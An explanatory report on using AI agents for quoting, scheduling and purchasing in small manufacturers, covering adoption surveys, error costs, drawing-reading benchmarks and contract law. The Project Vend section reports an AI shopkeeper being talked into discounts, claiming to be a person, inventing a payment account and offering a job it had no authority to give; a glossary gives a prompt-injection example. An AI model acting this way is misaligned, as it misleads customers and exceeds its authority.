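# AI agents in small and medium manufacturers: assuring reliability in quoting, scheduling, purchasing and shipping

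## What AI agents do in a small manufacturer's office

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using other programs, such as an office's existing email, stock list or accounts. The language model produces text by predicting what should come next. Small and medium manufacturers (up to 249 employees in British statistics, often up to 499 in American ones) are starting to try agents on the clerical work around production, including drafting quotes, changing the schedule, ordering material and booking shipments. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026), a trade press article from a software vendor, lists quoting, scheduling and quality reports as tasks for agents in machine shops. An agent doing this work handles records and messages and needs no access to the machines' controls.

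The agent works in a loop. The software around the model supplies a goal, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then writes a tool call, which is a single request from the agent to another program, such as to read stock levels or create an order. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call, or when the surrounding software reaches a limit on steps or time.

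Suppose a job needs 30 bars of aluminium. The agent checks the stock and finds 12. It then checks open supplier orders, finds none for that bar, looks up the last price paid and writes an order for 18. If it had found 20 bars due on Thursday, it might have checked whether Thursday was early enough and, if so, ordered nothing, even though nobody had written a rule for that case in advance.

With a fixed automation rule, a person decides the steps in advance. "When stock of this bar falls below 20, order 50 from the usual supplier" gives the same result every time, and anyone can check the rule by reading it. But it would still order the bars from a supplier who emailed last week to say he no longer sells them. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it can take that email into account. It can also misread the email, and two runs on the same email can lead to different steps, so reading the instructions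 is no longer enough to know what the software will do. A shop can find out whether a current model makes these choices well enough only by testing it on the shop's own cases.

A basic chatbot has a language model but no tools. The buyer pastes in the stock figures, gets a paragraph back and types the order herself, so she has a chance to catch any error before the order is placed. *Agentic AI*, by the Deloitte consultants Henderson, Chavali and Berckman (2025), makes the same distinction, saying that both kinds of software run on a language model but an agent adds memory, access to tools and the ability to plan and act. Many chat products now have tools too, so the label is a poor guide, and a manufacturer choosing software should ask what it can change without a person entering the change.

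### One order through a machine shop

The worked examples use one invented machine shop, which cuts metal parts to customers' drawings, and all its figures are illustrative. The shop has 12 machines and 45 staff, including one planner and one buyer but no data specialist. Each week it sends out 40 quotes averaging $8,000 and places 60 purchase orders averaging $1,500.

A customer emails a request for quotation, asking the price of 200 brackets made to an attached drawing and delivered in five weeks. Someone in the office reads the drawing and writes the routing, which is the sequence of operations the part goes through: saw the bar, mill two faces, drill, remove the burrs, send the parts out for anodising, inspect. They also write the bill of materials, which lists everything the part consumes, including threaded inserts and packaging. They work out the cost from the times in the routing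 and the prices in the bill of materials, then add a margin to get the quote. If the customer accepts, the planner makes the schedule by assigning each operation a machine and a date. The buyer sends purchase orders for any materials not in stock and for the anodising. Some weeks later, at dispatch, someone packs the brackets, prints a delivery note and books a carrier.

Records of this order end up in several places. The ERP (enterprise resource planning) system is the firm's main record of orders, stock, purchases and accounts. A manufacturing execution system (MES) records what happens on the shop floor, including which job ran on which machine and how many parts were good or scrapped. A shop this size may well have no MES, in which case a paper card travels with the job.

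| Step | Where the record usually sits | What commits the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Request for quotation | Email, with the drawing attached | Nothing yet |
| Routing and bill of materials | ERP system, often with a spreadsheet behind it | Overwriting the live version |
| Quote | ERP system or spreadsheet; a copy in email | Sending it to the customer |
| Schedule | ERP system, spreadsheet or whiteboard | Changing the plan the shop floor works from |
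| Purchase order | ERP system; the supplier's reply in email | Sending it to the supplier |
| Progress on the floor | MES or paper job cards | Recording an operation as finished |
| Dispatch | ERP system and the carrier's website | Booking the carrier, releasing the goods |

The right-hand column depends on the distinction between drafts and commits. A commit is an action that changes a live record or binds the firm to an outsider. A draft is a proposed action that does neither. A quote in a folder is a draft until somebody sends it. A change to the live schedule is a commit even though no outsider sees it, because a machinist will set up the wrong job if the change is wrong.

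Software labels can mislead here. Some ERP systems can reserve stock or email the supplier as soon as a user saves a purchase order as a "draft", and in those cases saving is a commit. An informal email asking a supplier to hold 18 bars may also be a commit. A firm has to check what each button does in its own systems.

The other terms describe how a firm limits an agent and how it tests one.

| Term | Meaning | In the example shop (figures illustrative) |
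|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A fixed rule in ordinary software, outside the model, that blocks or flags an action | Block any purchase order above $5,000 |
| Approval point | A step at which the agent must stop until a named person accepts, edits or rejects its draft | The buyer accepts each order before it goes out |
| Serious error | An error whose loss exceeds a sum the firm fixed in advance, or that touches safety, law or a customer's specification | Any loss above $2,000, or the wrong alloy at any price |
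| Replay test | Running the agent on past cases whose outcome the firm knows | Last year's requests for quotation, run again |
| Shadow run | Running the agent on live cases beside the staff without using its output | The agent drafts a schedule; the planner's own goes to the floor |
| Autonomy stage | A defined set of actions the agent may commit without prior approval | Repeat orders of standard bar under $500 |
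| Override rate | The share of the agent's drafts that staff edit or reject | 9 of 60 purchase orders, or 15% |
| Prompt injection | Text in a message or document that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction | A line in a supplier's PDF telling the reader to update the bank details |

### How many firms use agents

No official figure for 2026 appears to exist for AI agents in small manufacturers. In a Manufacturing Leadership Council survey from early 2025, reported by Henderson and colleagues, 6% of manufacturers were using "agentic AI", or agents, and 24% expected to be using them within two years. That survey is now dated, as is Britain's official one. *AI Adoption Research*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Of these, 16% used some form of AI, and 7% of that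 group used agents, which comes to about 1% of all firms.

The closest 2026 data on small manufacturers' use of agents comes from the World Manufacturing Report, launched at the World Manufacturing Forum in Milan. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI in fabbrica*, an Italian news item, fewer than 20% of manufacturing executives worldwide had adopted agents, and more than 60% planned to within two years. The item doesn't describe the sample or break the results down by firm size. Most executives who answer a global survey probably work at firms with far more than 45 people.

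Statistical offices publish figures for AI of any kind by firm size. Four recent sets come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) and Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Share using any AI |
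|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | Nationally representative, all sizes | 19.8% overall; 32% at 100–249 staff; 37% at 250 or more |
| Statistics Canada | April to May 2026 | 9,251 responses | 19.2% overall; 19.9% at 1–4 staff; 27.8% at 100 or more |
| ONS | June 2026 | UK businesses | 28% at 0–9 staff; 35% at 10 or more; 49% at 250 or more |
| UK government | October 2025 to January 2026 | 4,450 businesses; shares are of those handling digitised data | 51% at 10–49 staff; 58% at 50–249; 82% at 250 or more |

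Much of the variation in estimates of AI use comes from differences in the survey questions. The US Census Bureau asks about use in any business function in the past two weeks. Statistics Canada asks about use in producing goods or delivering services over twelve months, which may leave out office work. The UK government counts any use, including a free ChatGPT account. CFIB, a Canadian small-business association, counted firms that use generative AI to complete tasks and got 60% or more among those with 20 to 49 staff, the example shop's size band. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, places manufacturing in the lower half of sectors for AI use, based on national Census data from the winter of 2025–26. *Smart Manufacturing Adoption Study 2025* (Soileau and Harris, 2025), a university survey of mostly smaller American manufacturers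 that ran from May to September 2025, found that 11% of 110 respondents were actively using AI.

Most of this use appears to be of chatbots. Manufacturers told the ONS that they most commonly get AI as free-to-use software, which would seldom be connected to an ERP system. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, lists writing, document analysis and information search as the leading tasks for generative AI, and reports that 66% of firms that use AI use it only to assist people in their tasks. An agent that writes purchase orders would have to be part of a firm's existing business systems. When the UK government asked businesses that use AI whether their tools were integrated in this way, 12% of manufacturers said yes. That figure covers manufacturers of every size, including sole traders. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff in all sectors the share was 31%,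 so the share for manufacturers with about 45 staff may well be somewhere in between. Both figures count Microsoft's Copilot inside Word as integrated. Only 5% of businesses that use AI had tools that make decisions without a person.

Statistics Canada reports that among Canadian firms that use AI, the share with AI-based "decision making systems" rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in the year to spring 2026. Because the number of firms using AI also grew, this works out to a rise from about 0.7% to about 2.6% of all firms. The category is wider than agents, but it is closer to them than the survey's "virtual agents or chat bots" category, which also includes website chat windows.

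Vendors' surveys give far higher figures than official ones. Snowflake's *製造業がエージェント型AIでオペレーショナルROIを最大化する方法*, a Japanese-language page from a company that sells data software, reports that 51% of nearly 300 manufacturing decision-makers plan to have agents in live use within twelve months. *Rootstock Survey Finds Agentic AI Gaining Ground*, a press release from a company that sells ERP systems, reposted on NewsBreak, reports that 64% of manufacturers are "beyond exploration" with AI. Snowflake's figure measures plans, and Rootstock's includes pilots and every kind of AI, so neither shows how many machine shops let an agent place an order. The official figures suggest that very few do.

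### Why assurance differs in a small firm

A large manufacturer sends enough quotes to learn an agent's error rate quickly. Suppose an agent gets one quote in 200 badly wrong. A firm that sends 4,000 quotes a week would see about 20 bad ones every week. The example shop, with its illustrative 40 quotes a week, would see about one every five weeks. If errors occur independently, a four-week trial of 160 quotes has a 45% chance of producing no bad quotes, and the owner could easily conclude that the agent is safe.

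The cases also differ more from one another. BizTech's *How Manufacturers Can Use Agentic AI* (2026), an article in a technology reseller's magazine, recommends agents for highly repetitive processes with little variation and plenty of historical data. Quoting is close to the opposite in a shop that prices a new drawing several times a day. Forty good quotes for brackets are weak evidence that a quote for a thin-walled housing will be good.

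The records an agent would work from are often poor as well. Snowflake says 67% of manufacturing data is in unconnected databases, spreadsheets and loose files, though this is again a vendor's figure that helps sell its product. BizTech points to handwritten logs and word-of-mouth handovers between shifts, which work well enough for people but which an agent can't access. Office data is therefore harder to collect than, for example, temperature readings on a production line, although BDC, Canada's development bank, tells small manufacturers in *AI for smart manufacturing* that data in their industry "can be easily collected". In a machine shop, the typical gap is between the routing and the job card. For example, the routing allows 14 minutes for milling, but the machinist has needed 20 for years and has written 20 on every card, and nobody has corrected the ERP system. The estimator adds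 the difference from memory, while an agent would use the routing's figure and underprice the job.

The agent will usually be a bought product. Firms most often told DSIT that they planned to invest in off-the-shelf AI applications (65%) and AI inside tools they already had (59%). A shop that buys an agent may never see the instructions the vendor gives the model, and may not be told when the vendor switches models. It can still test the agent on its own cases and check the output, but this takes time and some skill. In Statistics Canada's survey, 12.0% of manufacturers cited a lack of skilled workers as a barrier to using AI, and 15.1% of firms with 20 to 99 employees cited cost. The UK government found that only 17% of AI-using firms with 10 to 49 staff had a formal AI policy, compared with 56% of large ones.

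A mistake that a large company would hardly notice can leave a small manufacturer short of cash. Say the example shop should have quoted $8,000 for a job, but the agent sent a quote for $6,000. If the shop normally keeps 10% of the price as profit (again illustrative), it needs the profit from two and a half ordinary $8,000 jobs to make up the missing $2,000. Three such quotes in one month might make it late paying wages.

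The planner also knows things she has not written down, such as that machine 7 drifts on cold mornings, or that one customer will take half an order early and another will send it back. An agent has no access to this knowledge, so its schedule can match every entry in the ERP system and still be wrong. She is also the only person who would spot the mistake, so when she is on holiday the shop loses both her knowledge and its check on the agent.

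One advantage of a small order volume is that the buyer can read every draft purchase order before it goes out, whereas a firm with thousands of orders has to sample. At an illustrative sixty orders a week and three minutes per draft, checking takes her three hours a week. If she also notes what she changed and why, the shop collects evidence about the agent from its ordinary work.

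## Quoting: from a customer's request to a price

A quoting agent starts with a customer's email and drawing and produces a price, a delivery date and a message to send. Each step uses the result of the one before. If the agent records the wrong alloy, it looks up the wrong bar price and cutting speed, and the quote is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The table shows each step for the bracket job, with illustrative figures.

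| Step | Typical error | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Prices one delivery of 200 parts and misses a later line asking for two of 100 | Software compares quantities and dates in the email, drawing and order form |
| Extract the material | Takes down aluminium 6061 where the drawing calls for 6082 | The grade must appear both in the drawing's text and in the shop's materials list |
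| Extract the tolerances (the permitted variation in each dimension) | Applies the general ±0.1 mm to a bore marked ±0.01 mm | The agent lists every tolerance tighter than the general one, and an estimator ticks them off |
| Extract the revision | Prices revision B when the email refers to C | Software compares the letter in the email, the file name and the drawing's title block |
| Find similar past jobs | Picks a bracket of the same shape in stainless steel, or from a batch of 5,000 | Software filters by material and batch size before the agent sees any job |
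| Estimate machine time | Leaves out a second set-up | Software flags any time outside the range of actual hours on similar jobs |
| Price the material | Uses a price from 14 months ago, or reads a price per kilo as a price per bar | Software rejects old prices and converts the units itself |
| Add the margin | Adds 20% to a $10,000 cost, giving $12,000, when the shop means 20% of the price, which needs $12,500 | A fixed formula computes the price and blocks anything below a minimum margin |
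| Promise a date | Offers the usual three weeks while the anodiser alone needs four | Software works out the earliest date from the live schedule and suppliers' lead times |
| Send | Writes one price in the email and another in the attached quote | Software compares every number in the message with the quote record |

The reading steps produce a short form with the quantity, material, tightest tolerance and revision. The shop can require the agent to copy the source wording beside each entry, so that an estimator can check four lines against the drawing without rereading the whole job. The form should accept "not stated" as an entry, because a model that has to fill every box may well make up a plausible value. If an agent gets each of the four entries right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right on 92% of quotes. At 40 quotes a week, the example shop would have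 about three with at least one wrong entry.

Customers make mistakes with material grades too. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on a model built for industrial purchasing, describes a buyer of fasteners who misspelled the steel grade 42CrMo with a similar-sounding Chinese character. General models often failed to recognise the grade or copied the misspelling, and the catalogue search then failed. This is one of the safer outcomes for a quoting agent, because a failed match stops the quote. If a model instead replaced an unclear grade with a common but wrong one, the wrong grade would pass a check against the materials list, so the form should also keep the customer's own wording.

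Machine time is harder to check because the drawing doesn't state it. If the routing allows 14 minutes to mill each bracket and the machinist needs 20, an order of 200 runs 20 hours over. At an illustrative machine rate of $80 an hour, that costs $1,600, twice the profit on an $8,000 job at a 10% margin. Software could compare the routing with the last few job cards and flag the gap, but only if somebody has typed the cards in.

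### Why errors that average zero still lose money

When an agent's cost estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors don't cancel out, because customers are more likely to accept the quotes that are too low.

Suppose a job costs $10,000 to make and the right price is $12,000, at which the shop wins 30% of such jobs. The agent's cost estimate is 15% low or 15% high with equal chance, and it adds the usual 20% to whichever figure it has. The price is then $10,200, which wins 60% of the time, or $13,800, which wins 10%. Over 100 quotes, all figures illustrative, the results are:

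| Cost estimate | Price | Quotes | Jobs won | Profit per job | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $12,000 | 100 | 30 | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| 15% low | $10,200 | 50 | 30 | $200 | $6,000 |
| 15% high | $13,800 | 50 | 5 | $3,800 | $19,000 |

With the errors, the shop wins 35 jobs instead of 30 but makes $25,000 instead of $60,000. Profit per won job falls from $2,000 to about $714, and 30 of the 35 won jobs (86%) are underpriced. The machines are also busier, so the shop may seem to be doing better.

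The general formula shows where the money goes. Write *e* for the error in the estimate (−0.15 or +0.15) and *w* for the chance of winning at the resulting price. The profit on a won job is $2,000 + $12,000 × *e*, so the average profit per quote is

$2,000 × average(*w*) + $12,000 × covariance(*w*, *e*).

The covariance measures how much winning and error move together. Here it is −0.0375, because low estimates win more often, and the formula gives $700 − $450 = $250 per quote. If customers ignored price and accepted 30% of quotes either way, the covariance would be zero and the errors would cancel. If they reacted more mildly, accepting say 40% of the low quotes and 20% of the high ones, profit per won job would be $1,400. Jobs that go out to several competing shops are therefore the riskiest to give to an imprecise agent.

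The shop learns the true cost only of the jobs it wins, and most of those will have run over the estimate. The owner may conclude that the agent always estimates low and add a flat surcharge, which brings the low quotes closer to the true cost but makes the high ones even harder to win. The important measure is the spread of the errors. Human estimators' errors vary too, so a shop should measure their spread before deciding that the agent's is too wide.

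### How well models read drawings

The best evidence on how well AI reads drawings comes from large sets of questions with known answers. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compiled 20,778 questions about 3,281 mechanical drawings and kept about a tenth of them for testing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the closed commercial models tested, correctly answered 98% of the questions about text and tables and 88% of those about dimensions and annotations, but only 58% of those that required matching different views of the same part. The material and revision usually appear as text in the title block, so an agent is likely to be most dependable on the entries that a person can check fastest. It is weaker on the shape of the part, which largely determines the machining time.

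A shop could get worse results than these. The drawings came from textbooks, handbooks and design websites, and Kou and colleagues say the set does not cover old blueprints or company-specific drafting habits. They also discarded many questions on which several strong models failed to agree, which probably removed some of the hardest. Newer models may do better, since those tested date from 2025 or earlier. Training a small model on drawings from the set raised its overall score from 60% to 85%, above Gemini's 77%, though it still reached only 64% on matching views.

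Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven newer models a harder test in *LED-BENCH*, using complete engineering sheets that included 45 mechanical drawings with 174 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the mechanical drawings, answering 59% of the questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if all its essential content was right, and engineers had chosen questions that combine several pieces of information, so this score is a poor guide to how often a model would misread a title block. In a sample of wrong answers from mechanical, architectural and transport drawings, 12% of the failures were errors in reading a local detail, and 47% were errors in working out how things on the sheet relate to one another.

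Enlarging parts of a drawing can help models read it. When Li and colleagues supplied four overlapping close-ups along with the full sheet, the average score of four models across all three kinds of drawing rose from 36% to 49%. But when the models first picked the region to look at and then reread it, their score on mechanical drawings fell from 44% to 36%. A shop can easily test the close-ups on its own drawings.

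### How well software estimates cost and time

If the customer sends a 3D model of the part, ordinary software can measure the shape exactly, so the language model needn't infer it from an image. *MillBill* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. Its language model revises a standard plan of operations, tools and cutting speeds, and fixed software generates the tool's path, simulates the cut and reports any deviation from the design. In simulations of 100 parts, 97.4% of the target surface was within 0.1 mm of the design. The best agent that wrote its own geometry code, running on GPT-6 Astra, reached 94.3%. The fixed software reached 97.0% without a language model, so the model contributed little to that score. Software can also calculate cutting time from the simulated path's length and speed, but a quote has to include set-up, deburring and inspection too.

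Another approach is to learn costs from past jobs. *Machine Learning-Based Manufacturing Cost Prediction from 2D Engineering Drawings via Geometric Features* (Arıkan, Özönder and colleagues, 2025) used 13,684 drawings of car suspension and steering parts, in a file format that stores lines and dimensions as data. The study trained separate decision-tree models, which are not language models, for each of 24 product groups. Average errors ranged from 4% to 19%, depending on the group and the method. The lowest errors came from groups of 91 and 34 drawings, where the test covered only about 14 and 5 parts. In the six groups with more than 1,000 drawings, the best method had an average error of 5% to 12.5%. The models also tended to underestimate the cost of more expensive parts, which would lead a shop to underprice those parts.

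With less history and more varied parts, the errors are much larger. In *CAD-feature enhanced machine learning for manufacturing effort estimation*, Ballegeer, Van Camp and colleagues (2026) used data on 503 sheet-metal parts whose bending times were measured on a production floor. Their best models were off by about 44% on average, compared with 107% for guessing the average time for every part. Even a small error is a large percentage of a short job, and some of these parts took only a few seconds to bend. The best model was off by about 20 seconds on parts that took 70 seconds on average.

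A 45-person machine shop is probably closer to the second case, with a few hundred varied but well-recorded jobs. An estimating error of 15%, as in the underpricing example, would be a good result by that standard. Neither study used a language model or covered the full range of work in a machine shop. To find its own agent's error rate, a shop will have to compare the agent's estimates with the hours recorded on finished jobs.

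### Discounts and Anthropic's shop experiment

Adding a margin is simple arithmetic, but pricing gets harder when the customer asks for a discount, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in 2025. *Project Vend* describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over the chat program Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, an AI safety company whose employees restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

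The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others made similar requests, the agent quoted prices without doing any research and sold many cubes for less than it had paid. Staff also persuaded it to give them discount codes and a few free items, including a cube. When one of them pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

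The agent did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, took up a suggestion to sell by pre-order and refused requests for harmful items. But around 1 April it sent messages claiming to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand, and Anthropic could not establish what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a second phase, in which the company moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and changed much of the software around the model. The stock list now showed what each item had cost. The agent got a customer database, a browser for checking suppliers' prices and delivery times, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so every purchase had to involve a person. New instructions required it to check the price and delivery time of any new product before answering the customer. Anthropic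 counts this requirement among its most effective changes. Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

A second agent, acting as the shop's chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so a manufacturer that has one copy of a model review another copy's quotes may gain less than it expects. A third agent, which handled only custom merchandise such as T-shirts, did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work.

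After these changes, staff could still lead the agents into mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree with an employee on a fixed price for January's onions until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeping agent, which had no authority to hire, responded to a report of shoplifting by offering an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It is also hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the model, tools and instructions over the same period, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

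Like a machine shop, Anthropic's shop takes special requests, buys goods to fill them, promises dates and faces customers who push for a lower price. Many of its customers, though, were trying to make the agent fail for fun. An industrial buyer is less interested in tricks but cares a lot about price, and may ask suppliers to quote the same part every year. The larger difference is that a reseller can look up what it paid for a tungsten cube, whereas a machine shop knows what a bracket cost only after making it. Showing the agent the purchase cost helped Anthropic, but for a manufacturer that figure would cover only the bar stock and not the hours needed to make the part.

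Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, tested a stricter design in simulated sales talks where customers changed quantities or asked for discounts and better terms. Ordinary code computed every price, and the model chose only whether to commit, commit with conditions or hold, and whether to involve a manager. Any quote with a margin below 5% or a discount above 8% went to a manager regardless of the model's output. Of 1,512 decisions, 42.5% went to a manager under these rules, 19.5% went to a salesperson because the model was unsure, and the system settled the other 38% by itself.

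Of those 574 automatic decisions, 15 were commitments whose margin fell below the floor at the next day's costs, compared with 26 when Liu and Du applied the pricing rules alone. The system also missed 15 of the 49 risky cases that no fixed rule covered. No commitment was below the floor at the cost known at the time. But the simulation supplied that cost, and a machine shop has to estimate it. A price floor protects the shop from discounts but not from a bad estimate. In the underpricing example, the $10,200 quote passes a 5% floor because its margin is 17% on the agent's estimate, although its true margin is 2%.

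### When an automated quote binds the firm

A wrong price costs the shop nothing if it can withdraw the quote in time. That depends first on whether the quote is an offer, meaning a proposal that becomes a contract as soon as the customer accepts it. A general price list usually isn't an offer, but a quote to a named customer that states the part, quantity, price and delivery date may well be. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of American sales law, a merchant who signs an offer that promises to stay open can't revoke it for the stated time, up to three months. A quote marked "valid for 30 days" can therefore hold the shop to its price for that long, even for goods made to order.

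A quote can bind a firm even if no person read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody at the firm knew the terms. The Act applies where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct, such as an exchange of quotes by email. According to the Act's official comment, the program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results.

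The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, takes a similar approach. An automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The Model Law is a template for legislatures and has legal force only in countries that enact it.

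Firms can also be liable for what their software tells customers even when no contract is in dispute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a manufacturer whose agent wrongly tells a customer that a part meets a standard could face the same kind of claim.

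The remaining defence, mistake, is narrow. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the program gave no chance to correct it. A firm whose own agent made the error has no such right and must rely on the general law. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, sets out the usual test in section 153. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and seriously affect the exchange, and the firm must not have taken on the risk of it. The firm must also show either that the customer caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

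A shop that quoted an $8,000 job at $800 could probably get out of the price, because any buyer would suspect a missing zero. A $6,000 quote for the same job would look like a competitive price. Courts are also more forgiving of typing and arithmetic errors than of poor judgement about costs, and underestimating machining time looks like poor judgement. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), the California Supreme Court released a car dealer from an advertised price of $25,995 that should have been $37,995, but a newspaper's typesetting error had caused the difference. A customer might also argue that a shop accepts the risk of wrong prices by letting an agent send them unchecked.

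When software acts for both sides, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held a cryptocurrency exchange liable for reversing trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. Because the seller's program followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended, and found no knowledge of a mistake. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its replies in advance.

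A shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in its quotes that they are invitations to order and that no contract exists until the shop confirms the order in writing. The shop then commits when it confirms the order, not when it sends the quote, so the estimator has a second chance to compare the price with the drawing. The rest of the quote has to agree with this wording, so "valid for 30 days" should come out. The wording also achieves little if the agent sends the confirmations too.

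## Production scheduling: from orders to a machine plan

When a customer accepts a quote, the planner has to fit the job in among the others. An agent can propose a start time for each operation and revise the plan when a machine breaks down or a customer wants an order sooner. A bad schedule is harder to spot than a bad price because every line can look reasonable. The loss appears days later as idle machines, overtime or a missed delivery.

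### The job-shop problem

Researchers call this task the job-shop problem. Each job is a series of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DScheLLM*, state the two basic rules in the usual way. Write *s* for the time an operation starts and *p* for the hours it takes. The precedence rule keeps a job's operations in the order of the routing:

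*s*(next operation) ≥ *s*(this operation) + *p*(this operation).

Under the capacity rule, a machine can work on only one operation at a time. If operations *a* and *b* need the same machine, then either *s*(*b*) ≥ *s*(*a*) + *p*(*a*) or *s*(*a*) ≥ *s*(*b*) + *p*(*b*).

Most real schedules also need release times and due dates. A job's release time is the earliest it can start, which is often when its material arrives. Its due date is the time by which the customer expects it.

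Many schedules satisfy all these rules, so the planner also needs an objective, a measure for choosing among them. One such measure is makespan, the time from the start of the plan until the last job finishes. Another is tardiness, the number of hours by which a job misses its due date, or zero if it finishes early or on time.

Suppose three jobs in the example shop each go through machine 1 and then machine 2, with these illustrative times:

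| Job | Hours on machine 1 | Hours on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

In the sequence B-C-A, the last job finishes at hour 10. No sequence can finish sooner, because machine 2 has nine hours of work and must wait at least one hour for its first part. But suppose A is due at hour 5, B at hour 9 and C at hour 12. With B-C-A, job A is five hours late, while with A-B-C all three jobs are on time and the last finishes at hour 12. Both schedules are valid, and the choice depends on whether the shop would rather finish all the work sooner or meet every due date.

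Three jobs can run in only six orders, so a planner can compare them by hand. Ten jobs that each visit ten machines allow about 10⁶⁵ combinations. For problems like this, shops can use a solver, a program that searches for the best schedule that obeys the rules and can sometimes prove that no better one exists. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave a commercial solver four problems of 18 to 139 operations. Within 20 seconds for each problem, it found a schedule and proved it was the best. A few days' work in a 12-machine shop may well be of similar size. For such a shop, the harder task is writing a correct formulation, the description of its jobs, machines and rules that the solver receives.

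### When the solver has the wrong facts

Now suppose the material for job B won't arrive until hour 6. The supplier said so in an email, but the agent missed it and told the solver that B could start immediately. The solver returns B-C-A and proves that this is the best order for the inputs it received.

| Plan | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A, as the solver expects | B 0–1, C 1–5, A 5–8 | B 1–5, C 5–8, A 8–10 | Hour 10 |
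| B-C-A, with B's material at hour 6 | B 6–7, C 7–11, A 11–14 | B 7–11, C 11–14, A 14–16 | Hour 16 |
| C-A-B, planned around the delay | C 0–4, A 4–7, B 7–8 | C 4–7, A 7–9, B 9–13 | Hour 13 |

The late delivery alone delays the finish by three hours, since even the best plan now ends at hour 13. Missing the email adds another three. The solver worked correctly, as B-C-A is the best answer to the problem it received. A check on precedence and machine capacity would also pass the schedule. To catch this error, software would have to compare B's release time with the latest delivery date the supplier has confirmed.

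A machinist who found no bar on the rack would probably start C right away, and the shop could still finish at hour 13. The full loss occurs only if the machinists follow the plan exactly. But if the shop had promised B for hour 5, someone would still have to call that customer.

### Three ways to use a language model

*Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 180 publications, divides this kind of work into formulating the problem, designing a method to solve it and validating the answer. A language model can write the schedule itself, translate a planner's request into constraints (rules that a solver must obey), or choose among existing scheduling tools. The model's role determines how much of the result ordinary software can check.

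| Design | What the language model produces | What software can verify | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the schedule | A start time for every operation | Whether the schedule obeys every recorded rule and, if a solver also runs, how far it is from the best one | Whether the records match the shop |
| Translates a request | New or changed constraints | Whether the schedule obeys the constraints, and whether anything else in the formulation changed | Whether the constraints say what the planner meant |
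| Chooses a tool | The name of a tool and its settings | Whether the tool ran on the right data and returned a valid schedule | Whether the tool suits this kind of case |

#### Writing the schedule

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Huawei model to write schedules directly. They used 20,000 generated problems, half of them for this task, with two to six jobs and machines each. They then tested it on a textbook problem from 1963, with six jobs on six machines, which they disturbed in 30 ways, for example by cancelling a job or closing a machine for maintenance. The model's revised schedule met all the rules in 73% of cases and was the best possible in 47%. A shop couldn't have run the eight schedules that broke the rules.

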